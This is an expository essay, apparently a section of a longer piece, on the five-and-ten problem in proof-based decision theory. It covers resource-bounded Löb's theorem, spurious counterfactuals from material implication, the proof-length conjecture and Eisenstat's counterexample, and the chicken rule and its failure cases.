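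Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, for example that an agent with limit k takes the $5. The theorem, in the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, has this hypothesis:

PA proves: for every k > k₁, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

Its conclusion is that there is a number k̂ such that, for every k > k̂, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Suppose PA can prove that, for every large enough k, if p(k) has a proof within the limit k, then p(k) is true. Then, for every large enough k, p(k) has such a proof. Critch's general form replaces the limit k with f(k), where f is any computable function that grows fast enough. The final version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019).

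The proof follows the steps of Löb's argument while keeping track of the number of symbols. Löb's sentence S was equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Here S is equivalent to "if S has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)", for some g much smaller than k. The argument produces a proof of S, which must fit within g symbols. If S has a proof of at most g symbols, PA must also be able to verify that proof and derive p(k) from it within k symbols.

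Both requirements can hold together because the proof of S is short. It mentions k only by writing it out as a numeral, and a binary numeral grows by only one digit when k doubles. So g can grow far more slowly than k. As long as verifying a proof doesn't take too many more symbols than the proof itself, everything fits within k symbols when k is large.

Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed that the length of a proof's verification is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, which is PA with two extra symbols for the two actions. Inside that system, the length of the verification of a proof of ℓ symbols is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem. The proof of this bound takes up well over half of their Lean formalisation.

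In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might be true but raised a different worry, that the threshold k̂ might be a non-standard number. The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but they also hold in non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If k̂ were one of these, no agent that anyone could run would ever reach it.

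But the threshold k̂ is an ordinary whole number, not just one that PA proves to exist. The theorem is a statement about PA, made from outside it, and the sentence that PA proves has k̂ written out in it, which is possible only for an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues state explicitly that k̂ is ordinary, and Lean has checked their proof.

### What the limited theorem settles for the two bills

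Suppose Demski and Garrabrant's agent can only use proofs of at most k symbols, and let P(k) be the sentence "A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=0" for this agent. The first six lines of the unlimited agent's derivation still hold with □ₖ in place of □, so PA proves the single statement that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k. This is the hypothesis of Critch's theorem, which implies that for every k above some threshold, P(k) has a proof within the limit, and so the agent takes the $5.

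The objection about limited search fails for this agent, because a limit protects the agent only while it is small. If the limit is shorter than the sentence P(k) itself, the agent can't find a proof of P(k), so it takes the $10 and ends up with more money than an agent that can search further.

The theorem also covers an agent that considers the $5 first because it expects a shorter proof for it. If the agent checks all proofs of up to k symbols for one that favours the $5 before it considers the $10, its code again guarantees that if X has a proof within the limit, X is true. When k is above the threshold, the agent takes the $5, however much work the other branch of the world program contains.

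The closest machine-checked relative of these agents is DIMCID, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is large enough. This includes an opponent that always cooperates, against which the implication seems plainly false and Critch, Dennis and Russell had said that DIMCID cooperates. If the implication has a proof within the limit, DIMCID defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the implication true. By the limited form of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent's program. Critch, Dennis and Russell knew the theorem well and still misjudged a program with one line of logic, which suggests that a designer could easily do the same.

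Critch had found a similar case in his blog post, where IndignationBot defects against every opponent, including a program that always cooperates, once its limit is large enough. He concluded that infinite computing resources were not the cause of such behaviour. He suspected that it also occurs outside formal logic, perhaps in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but said this would be much harder to make precise.

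Nobody has worked out the threshold for the two bills, and the available bounds allow it to be enormous. If verifying a 1,000-symbol proof took the sixteenth power of its length, the argument would need a limit above 10^48 symbols. That figure is an upper bound that comes from the method of proof, and the true threshold may be far lower. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a k-symbol proof of "□P → P". A polynomial answer with explicit constants would, Levine writes, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first experiment, Levine suggests running a limited proof search in a weak formal system for two specific programs and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. The same experiment with the two bills would show at what limit the agent switches from the $10 to the $5.

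Critch's theorem does not cover an agent that checks proofs strictly in order of length and stops at the first one favouring either bill. To establish the hypothesis for this agent, PA would have to prove that no earlier proof favours the $10.

When a limited search fails, PA can in principle always prove that it failed, by checking every proof up to the limit. In the unlimited case, by contrast, PA could never prove that Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $10. But the agent can use a proof of failure only if it is short enough, and Duclaux and colleagues show that it is sometimes longer than any proof the search examined. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, since finding it would make AntiBot cooperate. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects.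 If every failed search could be proved to fail in at most k symbols, there would be a proof that short that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it.

How much longer is unknown in general. The question is tied to the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, which is a limited form of consistency. The system can prove this statement for any particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still open whether about n symbols are enough, and nine of the 78 pairings in their table of programs depend on the answer.

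## What the case shows about the logical "if–then"

Every agent that wrongly takes the $5 does so because of a theorem about the $10, and if PA is sound, that theorem is true. The search order, the limit on proof length and the source of the proofs affect whether such a theorem exists and whether the agent finds it. They don't explain how a true statement about the $10 can mislead an agent that wants $10. That depends on what makes an action implication true.

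A proved implication about the action taken always gives the real result, because no other value would make it true. Every implication about a rejected action is vacuously true, so its truth is no evidence about what that action would have brought. With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities, the implications about the two bills come out like this:

| Action implication | True if the agent takes the $5? | True if the agent takes the $10? |
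|---|---|---|
| A=5 → U=5 | Yes | Yes |
| A=5 → U=0, A=5 → U=10 | No | Yes |
| A=10 → U=10 | Yes | Yes |
| A=10 → U=0, A=10 → U=5 | Yes | No |

Only the two correct implications are true in both columns, so a reader who sees the whole table can identify them. But the agent takes only one bill, so only one column describes what actually happens, and in that column all three implications about the rejected bill are true.

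Benja Fallenstein raised this point early on, in a comment on *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. Suppose the proof search finds "A=1 → U=5" and "A=2 → U=1,000". Slepnev's argument shows that the agent will output 2 and receive 1,000, but not that it would have received 5 if it had output 1. Fallenstein thought this last claim had no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search had found "A=1 → U=5".

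A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." Despite the name, the "if" part of a counterfactual may be true. For example, one can argue that Jones took arsenic by pointing out that if he had taken it, he would have exactly the symptoms he now has. An agent choosing between two bills seems to need an "if" of this sort, one that gives the right result both for the bill it takes and for the one it leaves.

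### A truthful adviser can do harm

Fallenstein also described a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a probability function confident only of truths leads the agent to action 2. This is a counterexample to a natural proposal that Fallenstein had once thought might work: choosing the function by how little probability it gives to false statements.

The trick is easier to see without the probabilities. Suppose an adviser names one utility for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher number. The adviser's statement about the rejected action is automatically true, so the adviser is truthful as long as the number for the chosen action is right. If one adviser says "1 for action 1, 5 for action 2", the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If another says "1,000 for action 1, 5 for action 2", the agent takes action 1 and gets 1,000. Both advisers are truthful,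 so a designer can't tell them apart by penalising false statements.

In general, a truthful adviser can steer the agent to any action that pays more than the lowest number the adviser can name. If that number is 0, the adviser can get the agent to take either bill.

Soundness doesn't help, since the harmful adviser never asserts a falsehood. More computing power doesn't help either. An adviser with unlimited computing power could work out in advance what the agent will do, and would then know that every implication about the other action is true. Slepnev made a similar point in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. If an agent in a deterministic world chooses one action, then under the logical "if" it is true that choosing another would have made Santa Claus appear. If the world is also computable, any reasonable formal system can prove this.

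Experience may not correct the error either. The agent observes only the outcome of the action it takes, which confirms the one implication that was already accurate. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general pattern in which a bad evaluation of an action stops the agent from taking it, which may remove the only feedback that could have shown the evaluation was bad. In the proof-based case, rejecting the action also makes the bad evaluation true.

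### Why provability did better than truth

Slepnev's 2010 agent also compares material implications, and it chooses well. A commenter on his post tried to capture its reasoning in three axioms, which inadvertently show why it works. For Newcomb's problem, with action 1 as taking only the second box, they amount to this:

- A is 1 or 2.
- A=1 → U=1,000,000, and A=2 → U=1,000.
- If "A=a → U=u" and "A=b → U=v" are true and u is greater than v, then A≠b.

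The third axiom looks like a plain statement that the agent doesn't take the worse option. A reply pointed out that the axioms contradict each other, and the contradiction takes only a few steps:

1. 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, so A≠2 by the third axiom.
2. "A=2" is therefore false, and "A=2 → U=2,000,000" is true.
3. 2,000,000 is greater than 1,000,000, so A≠1 by the third axiom.
4. A is then neither 1 nor 2, which contradicts the first axiom.

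So no program can follow the rule "take the action with the highest true implication", because whatever it outputs, the other action has a true implication with a higher number in it. Slepnev's agent can follow its own rule because that rule uses only implications the agent has proved. It chooses well because it can't find proofs of most of the true implications about the action it rejects. If it takes the $10, for example, "A=5 → U=1,000,000" is true, but if it had found a proof of that, it would have taken the $5.

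The reply also drew the general lesson that the rules for turning an agent's arguments into actions should not be among the axioms the agent argues from. An outsider can use those rules to check how the agent is doing.

In another thread, under *Decision Theory*, Demski said that false antecedents (the "if" parts) cause nonsensical reasoning in formal agents. The commenter TAG pointed out that a formal system contains only its axioms and what follows from them, so a false statement has this effect only if it leads to a contradiction there. Demski agreed and said he had meant "demonstrably false antecedents". Fallenstein's harmful adviser needs the implication only to be true, while a proof-based agent goes wrong only when its system can prove the implication. One participant in the 2010 discussion concluded that the difference between truth and provability "is actually the heart of decision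 theory".

This protection is weak because it depends on what the agent's system fails to prove, not on the implications themselves. Anyone who assumes that PA is sound can prove that an agent with the highest-value rule takes the $10, and can then prove any implication that begins "if the agent takes the $5". If the agent has a limit on proof length, PA itself can prove all this, but only with proofs longer than the limit. Slepnev said of his 2011 agent that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

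The protection also covers only the agent's own choice. When Slepnev's rule is used to advise a program that always outputs Low, it may recommend Med because PA proves that the program never outputs Med. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use this case to ask what it means to say what "would happen" if that program chose High. They also ask how complex a decision procedure must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is one. The question may have no answer for the rock. But an agent often has to judge the options open to others, and it can't rely on this method to do so.

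### Serious and silly implications

Slepnev wanted a way to separate "serious" implications such as "A=10 → U=10" from "silly" ones such as "A=10 → U=0". In 2011 he wrote that nobody could say exactly what the difference was. A commenter suggested two tests, and Slepnev replied that people on a private mailing list had already proposed both.

One test is whether the implication can be proved without using the agent's code. Such a proof treats the agent as an unknown program with one output, so it is valid for every program in the agent's place, including one that takes the $10. That program makes "A=10 → U=0" false, so the implication has no such proof. The test therefore works for the two bills, accepting exactly the implications that are true in both columns of the table.

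Working out an action's consequences without reading the agent's code runs into trouble when the world contains a second program that always acts like the agent, such as agent2 in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent in fact takes both boxes, proving "A=1 → U=1,000,000" requires showing that the two programs are equivalent, which requires reading the agent's code. Otherwise, one treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, the answer that proof-based agents were meant to avoid.

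Slepnev's own objection was that the agent doesn't receive the world already divided into itself and everything else. Nesov ran into the same obstacle when he considered swapping the agent for an equivalent program that the formal system can't analyse, so that the system could prove nothing about the agent's choice. To make the swap, one must first find every instance of the agent in the world, and someone who can do that has "already solved the problem".

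Under the other test, an implication is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its first part is false or that its second part is true. The second condition is too strict. If the agent gets utility 7 whatever it does, the shortest proof of "A=5 → U=7" first proves "U=7", yet the agent should believe the implication. The same reader later conceded that an unconditional proof of the outcome is probably harmless.

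The implication "A=10 → U=0" seems to be true only because its first part is false, but proving it doesn't require first proving that the agent rejects the $10. In the derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, Löb's theorem yields "A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=0", and "A=5" follows from it two lines later. One can also apply Löb's theorem directly to "A=5", which takes much the same steps in a different order. Which proof is shorter probably depends on details of the formal system that have nothing to do with money, and Slepnev objected to the test because someone could tamper with such details.

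### The proof-length conjecture

Scott Garrabrant later proposed a related idea at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He suggested that, for a supposition φ and a possible consequence ψ, if "φ → ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ → not ψ", then ψ is what would really follow from φ. The idea seemed too simple to be right, and participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture", but for a while they couldn't find a good counterexample.

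The conjecture gives the right answer for the two bills. "A=10 → U=10" has a proof of a few lines, while "A=10 → U≠10" requires Löb's theorem. But if the natural proof involves a long computation, the shortest way to prove either implication is from "A≠10". Neither proof is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't favor either implication. Refuting it requires a case where the wrong implication is easy to prove and the right one is hard or impossible.

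Sam Eisenstat found one, which he presents in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't:

```
U():
    if A() is 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:  return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A=1 → U=10":  return 1
    otherwise:                  return 2
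```

Both programs need an oracle, but PA can describe them. Since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. Yet PA proves "A=1 → U=0". To see this, reason inside PA and suppose that A=1 and U is not 0:

1. Action 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent, so PA must be consistent.
2. The agent outputs 1 only if PA proves "A=1 → U=10", so PA proves it.
3. PA can check that proof and see from the code how the agent responds to it, so PA proves "A=1", and with line 2 it proves "U=10".
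4. If PA also proved "A=1 → U=0", it would prove "U=0" and contradict itself. By line 1 it doesn't, so PA does not prove "A=1 → U=0".
5. PA therefore remains consistent when "A=1 and U≠0" is added as an axiom.

This means PA with the added axiom "A=1 and U≠0" proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this strength can do that. So PA refutes "A=1 and U≠0", which is the same as proving "A=1 → U=0".

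PA does not prove the opposite, "A=1 → U≠0". Adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a consistent system. This system proves that the agent's search succeeds, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. It therefore proves that A=1 and U=0, which it could not consistently do if PA proved "A=1 → U≠0". So PA doesn't prove "A=1 → U=10" either, and the agent's search fails and the agent takes action 2.

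Thus A=1 provably implies U=0, and no proof of any length shows that it implies the opposite. By Garrabrant's conjecture, an agent that took action 1 would get nothing, and PA would be inconsistent. On this account, the consistency of arithmetic would depend on which of two actions a small program chooses.

Intuition may be a poor guide to such a strange case, and Eisenstat writes that one might reasonably spread one's belief between 0 and 10. But he thinks a theory of counterfactuals should not be certain of the less plausible answer. He also locates the fault in line 2, where the argument goes from the agent's action back to the success of its search. This step is logically valid, but the search causes the action, and the question of what would happen if the agent took action 1 is about the action's effects, not what must have caused it. Judea Pearl's method of surgery on causal graphs,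 which Yudkowsky applied to Drescher's puzzle, avoids such backward inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat observes that logic still has no good analogue of this method.

The example holds even when both implications have proofs. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the argument for "A=1 → U=0" still works, and according to Eisenstat's post, the proof's length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove "A=1 → U=10", but that proof must be longer than n symbols, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The proof consists of running the whole search and showing that the agent takes action 2. So PA proves the intuitively right answer only vacuously, because A=1 is false.

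*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, a follow-up on the same forum, tries to rescue the idea. It starts from a set of axioms that may be contradictory and gives each statement a value between 0 and 1. The value is close to 1 if the statement has a short proof from those axioms and its negation has only a much longer one. For Eisenstat's world, the axioms include both "A=1" and "PA is consistent". "U=10" follows from these directly by reading the world program, whereas deriving "U=0" requires going through the proof of Gödel's second theorem. "U=10" therefore correctly gets a value close to 1.

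This fix requires someone to choose to add the consistency of PA to the axioms, which means holding that fact fixed while supposing that the agent acts differently. Drescher's 2009 question about which facts an agent should keep when it evaluates an action then becomes a question about which axioms to add. The values are also not very informative about a supposition that is easy to refute, since everything then has a short proof. By contrast, a mathematician can reason with some confidence about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the shortest refutation of that supposition is very long. According to a note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

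*Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length, building it into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has settled them. This variant gives a well-defined answer about every impossible supposition, but Eisenstat's example shows that a well-defined answer can still be wrong.

### Is the logical "if" to blame?

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Chris Leong, who has written often about counterfactuals on LessWrong, argues that the puzzle arises because researchers use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if" so that they can reuse proof search. This approach gets impressively far, and it is unsurprising that it breaks down somewhere. Leong expects that almost any other design would avoid the problem, so solving the five-and-ten problem is little evidence that a new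 theory is a good theory of counterfactuals.

The derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent supports the first part of this. It needs the step "A≠10 → (A=10 → U=0)", which holds only because a material implication is true whenever its first part is false. Without that step, a proof of the agent's sentence no longer makes the sentence true, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. A proof system doesn't have to use material implication, either. Więckowski (2025), in *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, builds proof systems with separate rules for counterfactual assumptions.

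Other kinds of "if" fail besides the material implication. Jessica Taylor, whose work in linear logic Leong was discussing, replied that evidential decision theory also has trouble with the two bills. An agent using this theory considers what it should expect given each action. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so its expectation for the $10 is undefined. Causal decision theory avoids this by imagining a physically impossible event, but Taylor suggested that a demon that destroys the universe whenever physics is violated would upset its calculations. Leong granted that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still held that it is hard only for systems with a particular vulnerability.

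A replacement for the logical "if" would have to do more than Leong's diagnosis suggests. On the usual philosophical account, "if P were the case, Q would be" is true when Q holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which P holds. The agent's program determines its output, so if it takes the $5, there is no possible world in which that same program takes the $10. The account then makes every counterfactual about taking the $10 true, because no world could make one false, and this is the same result the logical "if" gives. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say that the agent needs "counterlogicals", suppositions that are logically impossible, and that this need rules out most existing accounts. The wiki entry *5-and-10* likewise presents the puzzle as a question about how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals.

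People seem to make sense of some impossible suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), much of the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. They think this counterfactual would still seem correct after a proof that P is not NP, although formally any other consequence would then follow from P = NP just as well.

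The agent's case is harder to picture. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would break if it output something it doesn't output, and what would happen to all the other programs. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful or that a satisfactory theory exists. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is more optimistic and calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Its evidence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture such as the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is good evidence about people who don't know which one is the contradiction, but an agent that has proved "A≠10" is more like a mathematician who has finished the proof.

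Leong doesn't deny that agents need some account of counterfactuals. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019) had aimed to give counterfactuals a philosophical foundation and leave the formal scheme for later. Leong thinks the five-and-ten problem reveals a defect in one way of handling them, the logical "if–then", while Demski thinks it shows that nobody has a way that works.

Demski's main evidence is that people take the $10, even someone who can picture taking the $5 only as a result of having gone blind. In terms of the table, this person is in the same position as the agent that takes the $5, since each holds an arbitrary belief about the bill they leave, but only the agent leaves the better bill. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something we don't yet understand.

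Demski and Garrabrant also warn that the puzzle looks easier from outside than it is. Whoever writes the problem down describes the world, then supplies an agent, and can try another if the first does badly. That person has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has no such hole to fill. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, but point out that this wouldn't explain how real agents make good decisions.

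David Manheim, commenting on *Decision Theory*, suggested that people reason about a simplified model of themselves and are very good at asking what that model would do. Someone with a report due at ten in the morning can compare working until three with sleeping first, because they know roughly how well they write when tired, both from their own experience and from other people's. The model also lacks the detail needed to prove what they will do. If Manheim is right, people escape the trap partly because they don't know themselves as well as the agent knows its code.

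The commenter Shmi doubted that an agent needs to consider the other action, since it could examine its own algorithm, see that this leads to the $10, and stop. Nesov asked what the agent should do if the examination shows that it takes the $5. The agent can't yet tell whether this is its real choice or a mistaken hypothesis that its own decision will make impossible. If it goes along with whatever it finds, it will take the $5 because it predicted that it would. So it has to reason about predictions that may turn out to be impossible in order to respond to them sensibly.

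Taylor rejects the shared assumption that a choice requires logically impossible worlds. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that takes action X, then later simulates its own source code and finds that the code outputs X. The robot still believes it could have taken Y. If the code is fixed, that belief seems to require a world in which the same code outputs Y.

One of Taylor's two solutions is to say that there is no fact about what would have happened. Material implications guide the agent while it is undecided, and those about the rejected actions become vacuous once it knows its choice. This closely fits the behavior of Slepnev's agent. Taylor sees two problems with this solution. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early gets spurious implications, and one agent can hardly judge another's choice, because the two know different things and so have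 different implications to work with.

Taylor prefers to suppose instead that the code is different. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had some other source code and would have seen that code when it looked. This supposition breaks no law of logic, and a proof that the actual code outputs X doesn't prevent evaluating Y, because under the supposition the robot doesn't have the actual code.

In the comments, Demski doubted that such worlds would be a good guide. He imagined an agent that repeatedly faces the choice, with a left path that always yields 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that would go right despite everything it has learned. The most plausible world containing that version may be very different from the real one, perhaps one where the right path usually yields 100. The agent would then go right for a reason unrelated to its own situation.

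Taylor replied that the rival view is stranger, since it asks the agent to imagine that a program that always picks the best path has picked the worse one. Taylor thought it more natural to infer that the program was never a perfect optimiser. Demski then sketched how the agent might fail to learn. Suppose that some imaginable versions of it go right on one turn in ten, and that a few of these live in very rich worlds. Whenever the agent's record nears nine left turns in ten, going right would make it resemble one of the versions in a rich world, so it goes right again. Demski admitted that this argument was loose. By the end of the exchange he found Taylor's approach more plausible, though he still expected it to fail in this way. Taylor had no finished theory to test against the objection, and claimed only that a theory of different source code, unlike a theory of impossible worlds, faces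 no logical contradiction.

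## Changes to the agent that stop the spurious proof

Nobody has a finished theory of what would follow if a program did something it doesn't do, but a designer may be able to get the agent to take the $10 without one, just by stopping the spurious proof. Most lines in the derivation for Demski and Garrabrant's agent follow from the payoffs, standard logic or Löb's theorem, so the designer can't change them. Two lines depend on how the designer wrote the agent: line 1, that a proof of P makes the agent take the $5, and line 5, that taking the $5 makes P true. Each repair below breaks one of these two lines.

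A repair also has to work in Slepnev's second world, where the $10 branch runs a long computation before paying. Some repairs seem to work only because the natural proof for the $10 is short.

### The chicken rule

Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 on a mailing list about decision theory, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He had in mind agents without an oracle. That December, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result there, and Slepnev published the proof in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent reasons in a formal system S and works like this:

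1. If S proves "A≠a" for some action a, output a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find some utility u such that S proves "A=a → U=u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Output the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev applied the agent to Newcomb's problem. For the two bills, the proof that it takes the $10 needs two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A=5 → U=5" and "A=10 → U=10". Both follow from the world program alone.

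**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no wrong value for either bill. Suppose S proves "A=10 → U=0". By Lemma 1 it also proves "A=10 → U=10", and U can't be both, so S proves "A≠10". Step 1 then makes the agent output an action that S has proved it won't output. S has therefore proved a false statement, so it isn't sound. The same argument works for any other wrong value and for the $5.

Step 2 therefore finds 5 and 10, and step 3 outputs 10. If S is sound, step 1 never selects an action, and it matters only because it would select one if S contained a proof that triggered it.

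The rule invalidates line 1 of the derivation. Combining a proof of P with the natural proof for the $10 gives a proof of "A≠10", and an agent with the rule no longer responds to that proof by comparing 5 with 0. Line 5 still holds, since P would still be true if the agent took the $5.

The change is easiest to see if step 1 checks the $5 before the $10. If S proves "A=10", it also proves "A≠5", so the protected agent takes the $5. If S doesn't prove "A=10", the agent takes the $10, either in step 1 or because it finds the natural values. So "A=10" is true exactly when S doesn't prove it, like the sentence Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem, which is true and unprovable in any sound system. For Demski and Garrabrant's agent, "A=5" is instead equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, which is always provable.

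Slepnev's post originally stated that a wrong value would make S inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference matters because the rule can itself cause the wrong choice if S is consistent but unsound. The earlier example, PA with the added false axiom "PA proves a contradiction", is such a system. It proves that every statement has a proof, so it proves that the agent's step 1 outputs whichever action it checks first. If that is the $10, the system proves "A=10" and therefore "A≠5". Because it is consistent, it does not prove "A≠10". The agent checks the $10 and finds no proof against it, then checks the $5, finds a proof against it, and takes the $5.

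The long computation does not affect Slepnev's agent, because the natural proof for the $10 still exists and the oracle reports it whatever its length.

### What the rule costs

Step 1 needs a provability oracle. A limit on proof length avoids this, but then the designer has to know roughly how long the natural proofs are.

For some worlds, an ordinary program can also calculate what the oracle agent would do. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the method, which treats statements about the agent and the world as letters in provability logic, where □ means "PA proves". Suppose the world gives utility 10 for the first action and 5 for the second, and the agent takes the first action if PA proves that it leads to 10, and otherwise takes the second. Let a stand for "the agent takes the first action" and u for "the utility is 10". The agent's program gives a ↔ □(a → u), and the world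 program gives u ↔ a. Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, since it is a truth of logic, so a is true.

By a theorem of provability logic, such an equation has a solution whenever every occurrence of a on the right lies inside a □, and a program can find the solution. The method suits puzzles like this one, whose payoffs depend only on the agent's action and on what PA proves. A world of physical objects changing over time is hard to write in this form.

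Benson-Tilsen had other reservations. An agent with the rule seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. In a sound system, step 1 never selects an action, and if it did, it would ignore the payoff, so an agent looking for improvements may decide to delete it. The rule is useful because it blocks proofs that would exist without it, but to see this, the agent has to work out what an edited version of itself would do.

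The rule uses the same trick as the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts: a program can ask for the prediction about itself and do the opposite. Nesov saw the agent's ignorance of its own action as useful, since the rule prevents proofs of "A=10" on its own but still allows proofs of "A=10 → U=10". He suggested that controlling an event might mean making it unpredictable in itself but predictable once one supposes a particular action.

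Nesov tried extending the trick to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent. The agent could simulate the predictor, and if it then treated the prediction as settled, it would take both boxes. Nesov's agent takes both boxes if it finds an early proof that the predictor expects it to take one. This is meant to stop such a proof from existing, so that the prediction still depends on the agent's choice. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov replied that he was collecting uses of the trick and had no complete algorithm. He left proving that both parties then choose well as an open problem.

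The order in which step 1 checks the actions can also matter. Suppose two agents with the rule play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs of 0 to 3 as before. If they are exact copies, they cooperate. Now suppose they differ only in step 1, where the first player checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first.

1. In PA with the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction", step 1 runs for both players. The first defects and gets 3, and the second cooperates and gets 0.
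2. This enlarged system is consistent and contains all of PA's theorems. So the only value PA can prove for the first player's defection is 3, and the only value it can prove for the second player's cooperation is 0.
3. Defecting always pays at least 1, so the second player never prefers to cooperate.
4. If PA proved the value 3 for the first player's defection, the first player would defect and get 3, which requires the second to cooperate. By line 3, the second doesn't.
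5. So PA proves no value for the first player's defection, and the first player gives up in step 2.

Swapping two checks that never find anything is thus enough to make cooperation break down. One reader of Slepnev's post had suggested that the agent value an action at 0 when it can prove nothing about that action. Slepnev agreed that this would work as an algorithm, but he didn't want to call the agent optimal in worlds where some actions have no provable utility. He noted that such worlds often arise when two different agents play each other.

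*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can fail because it looks only for proofs about the agent's choice, and not for proofs about things correlated with that choice. Imagine an agent that pictures a number only just before choosing it. From a scan of its brain, the agent might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 would require it to picture 10 as well, which is a contradiction, so the agent could prove that taking the $10 gives any utility whatsoever. A perfect predictor's forecast of the choice could replace the picture in this argument.

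This objection fails against Slepnev's agent. If S proves that the agent will not picture 10, and also that it would picture 10 if it took the $10, then S proves "A≠10". Step 1 depends only on whether a proof exists, not on which fact the proof starts from. The objection does apply to an agent that checks only the conclusions it has already reached. The post also calls the rule "a hack" that removes one contradiction without settling how to construct counterfactuals, and this criticism is harder to answer.

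### A world where the protected agent still chooses wrongly

Suppose action 2 always yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Any agent that takes action 1 gets 10, because PA is sound and cannot have proved that the agent wouldn't take it. A program that outputs 1 without reasoning therefore gets 10, but an agent that reasons in PA and follows the chicken rule takes action 2 and gets 5.

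Let C be the statement "A=1 → □(A≠1)", which means that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it doesn't. The argument uses Löb's theorem on C:

1. Suppose that C has a proof. Action 1 pays 0 whenever PA proves "A≠1", so PA also proves "A=1 → U=0".
2. Now suppose that the agent takes action 1. If it does so in step 1 of its program, PA proves "A≠1", and C is true.
3. If it does so in step 3, it has found a value for action 1 at least as high as the 5 it found for action 2. So PA proves "A=1 → U=v" for some v of at least 5. Together with line 1, this proves "A≠1", and C is true again.
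4. So □C → C, and PA can prove this from the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA therefore proves "A=1 → U=0". The agent values action 1 at 0 and action 2 at 5, and it takes action 2.

The chicken rule guarantees that PA stays consistent if one adds "A=1" as an axiom, so the agent can always reason about taking action 1 without contradiction. But here the enlarged system proves that the agent's only reason for taking action 1 is that PA proved it wouldn't. This doesn't matter in the five-and-ten problem, because the $10 bill is worth $10 whatever the agent's reason for taking it. In this world the payoff depends on the reason, so the agent evaluates action 1 under conditions that never occur.

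The world is arguably unfair, since its payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on the agent's output. Every agent does badly in some unfair world. For any program with two actions, someone can write a world that pays only agents that act differently from that program. That program would lose whichever action it took, but the agent here would have got 10 if it had taken the other action.

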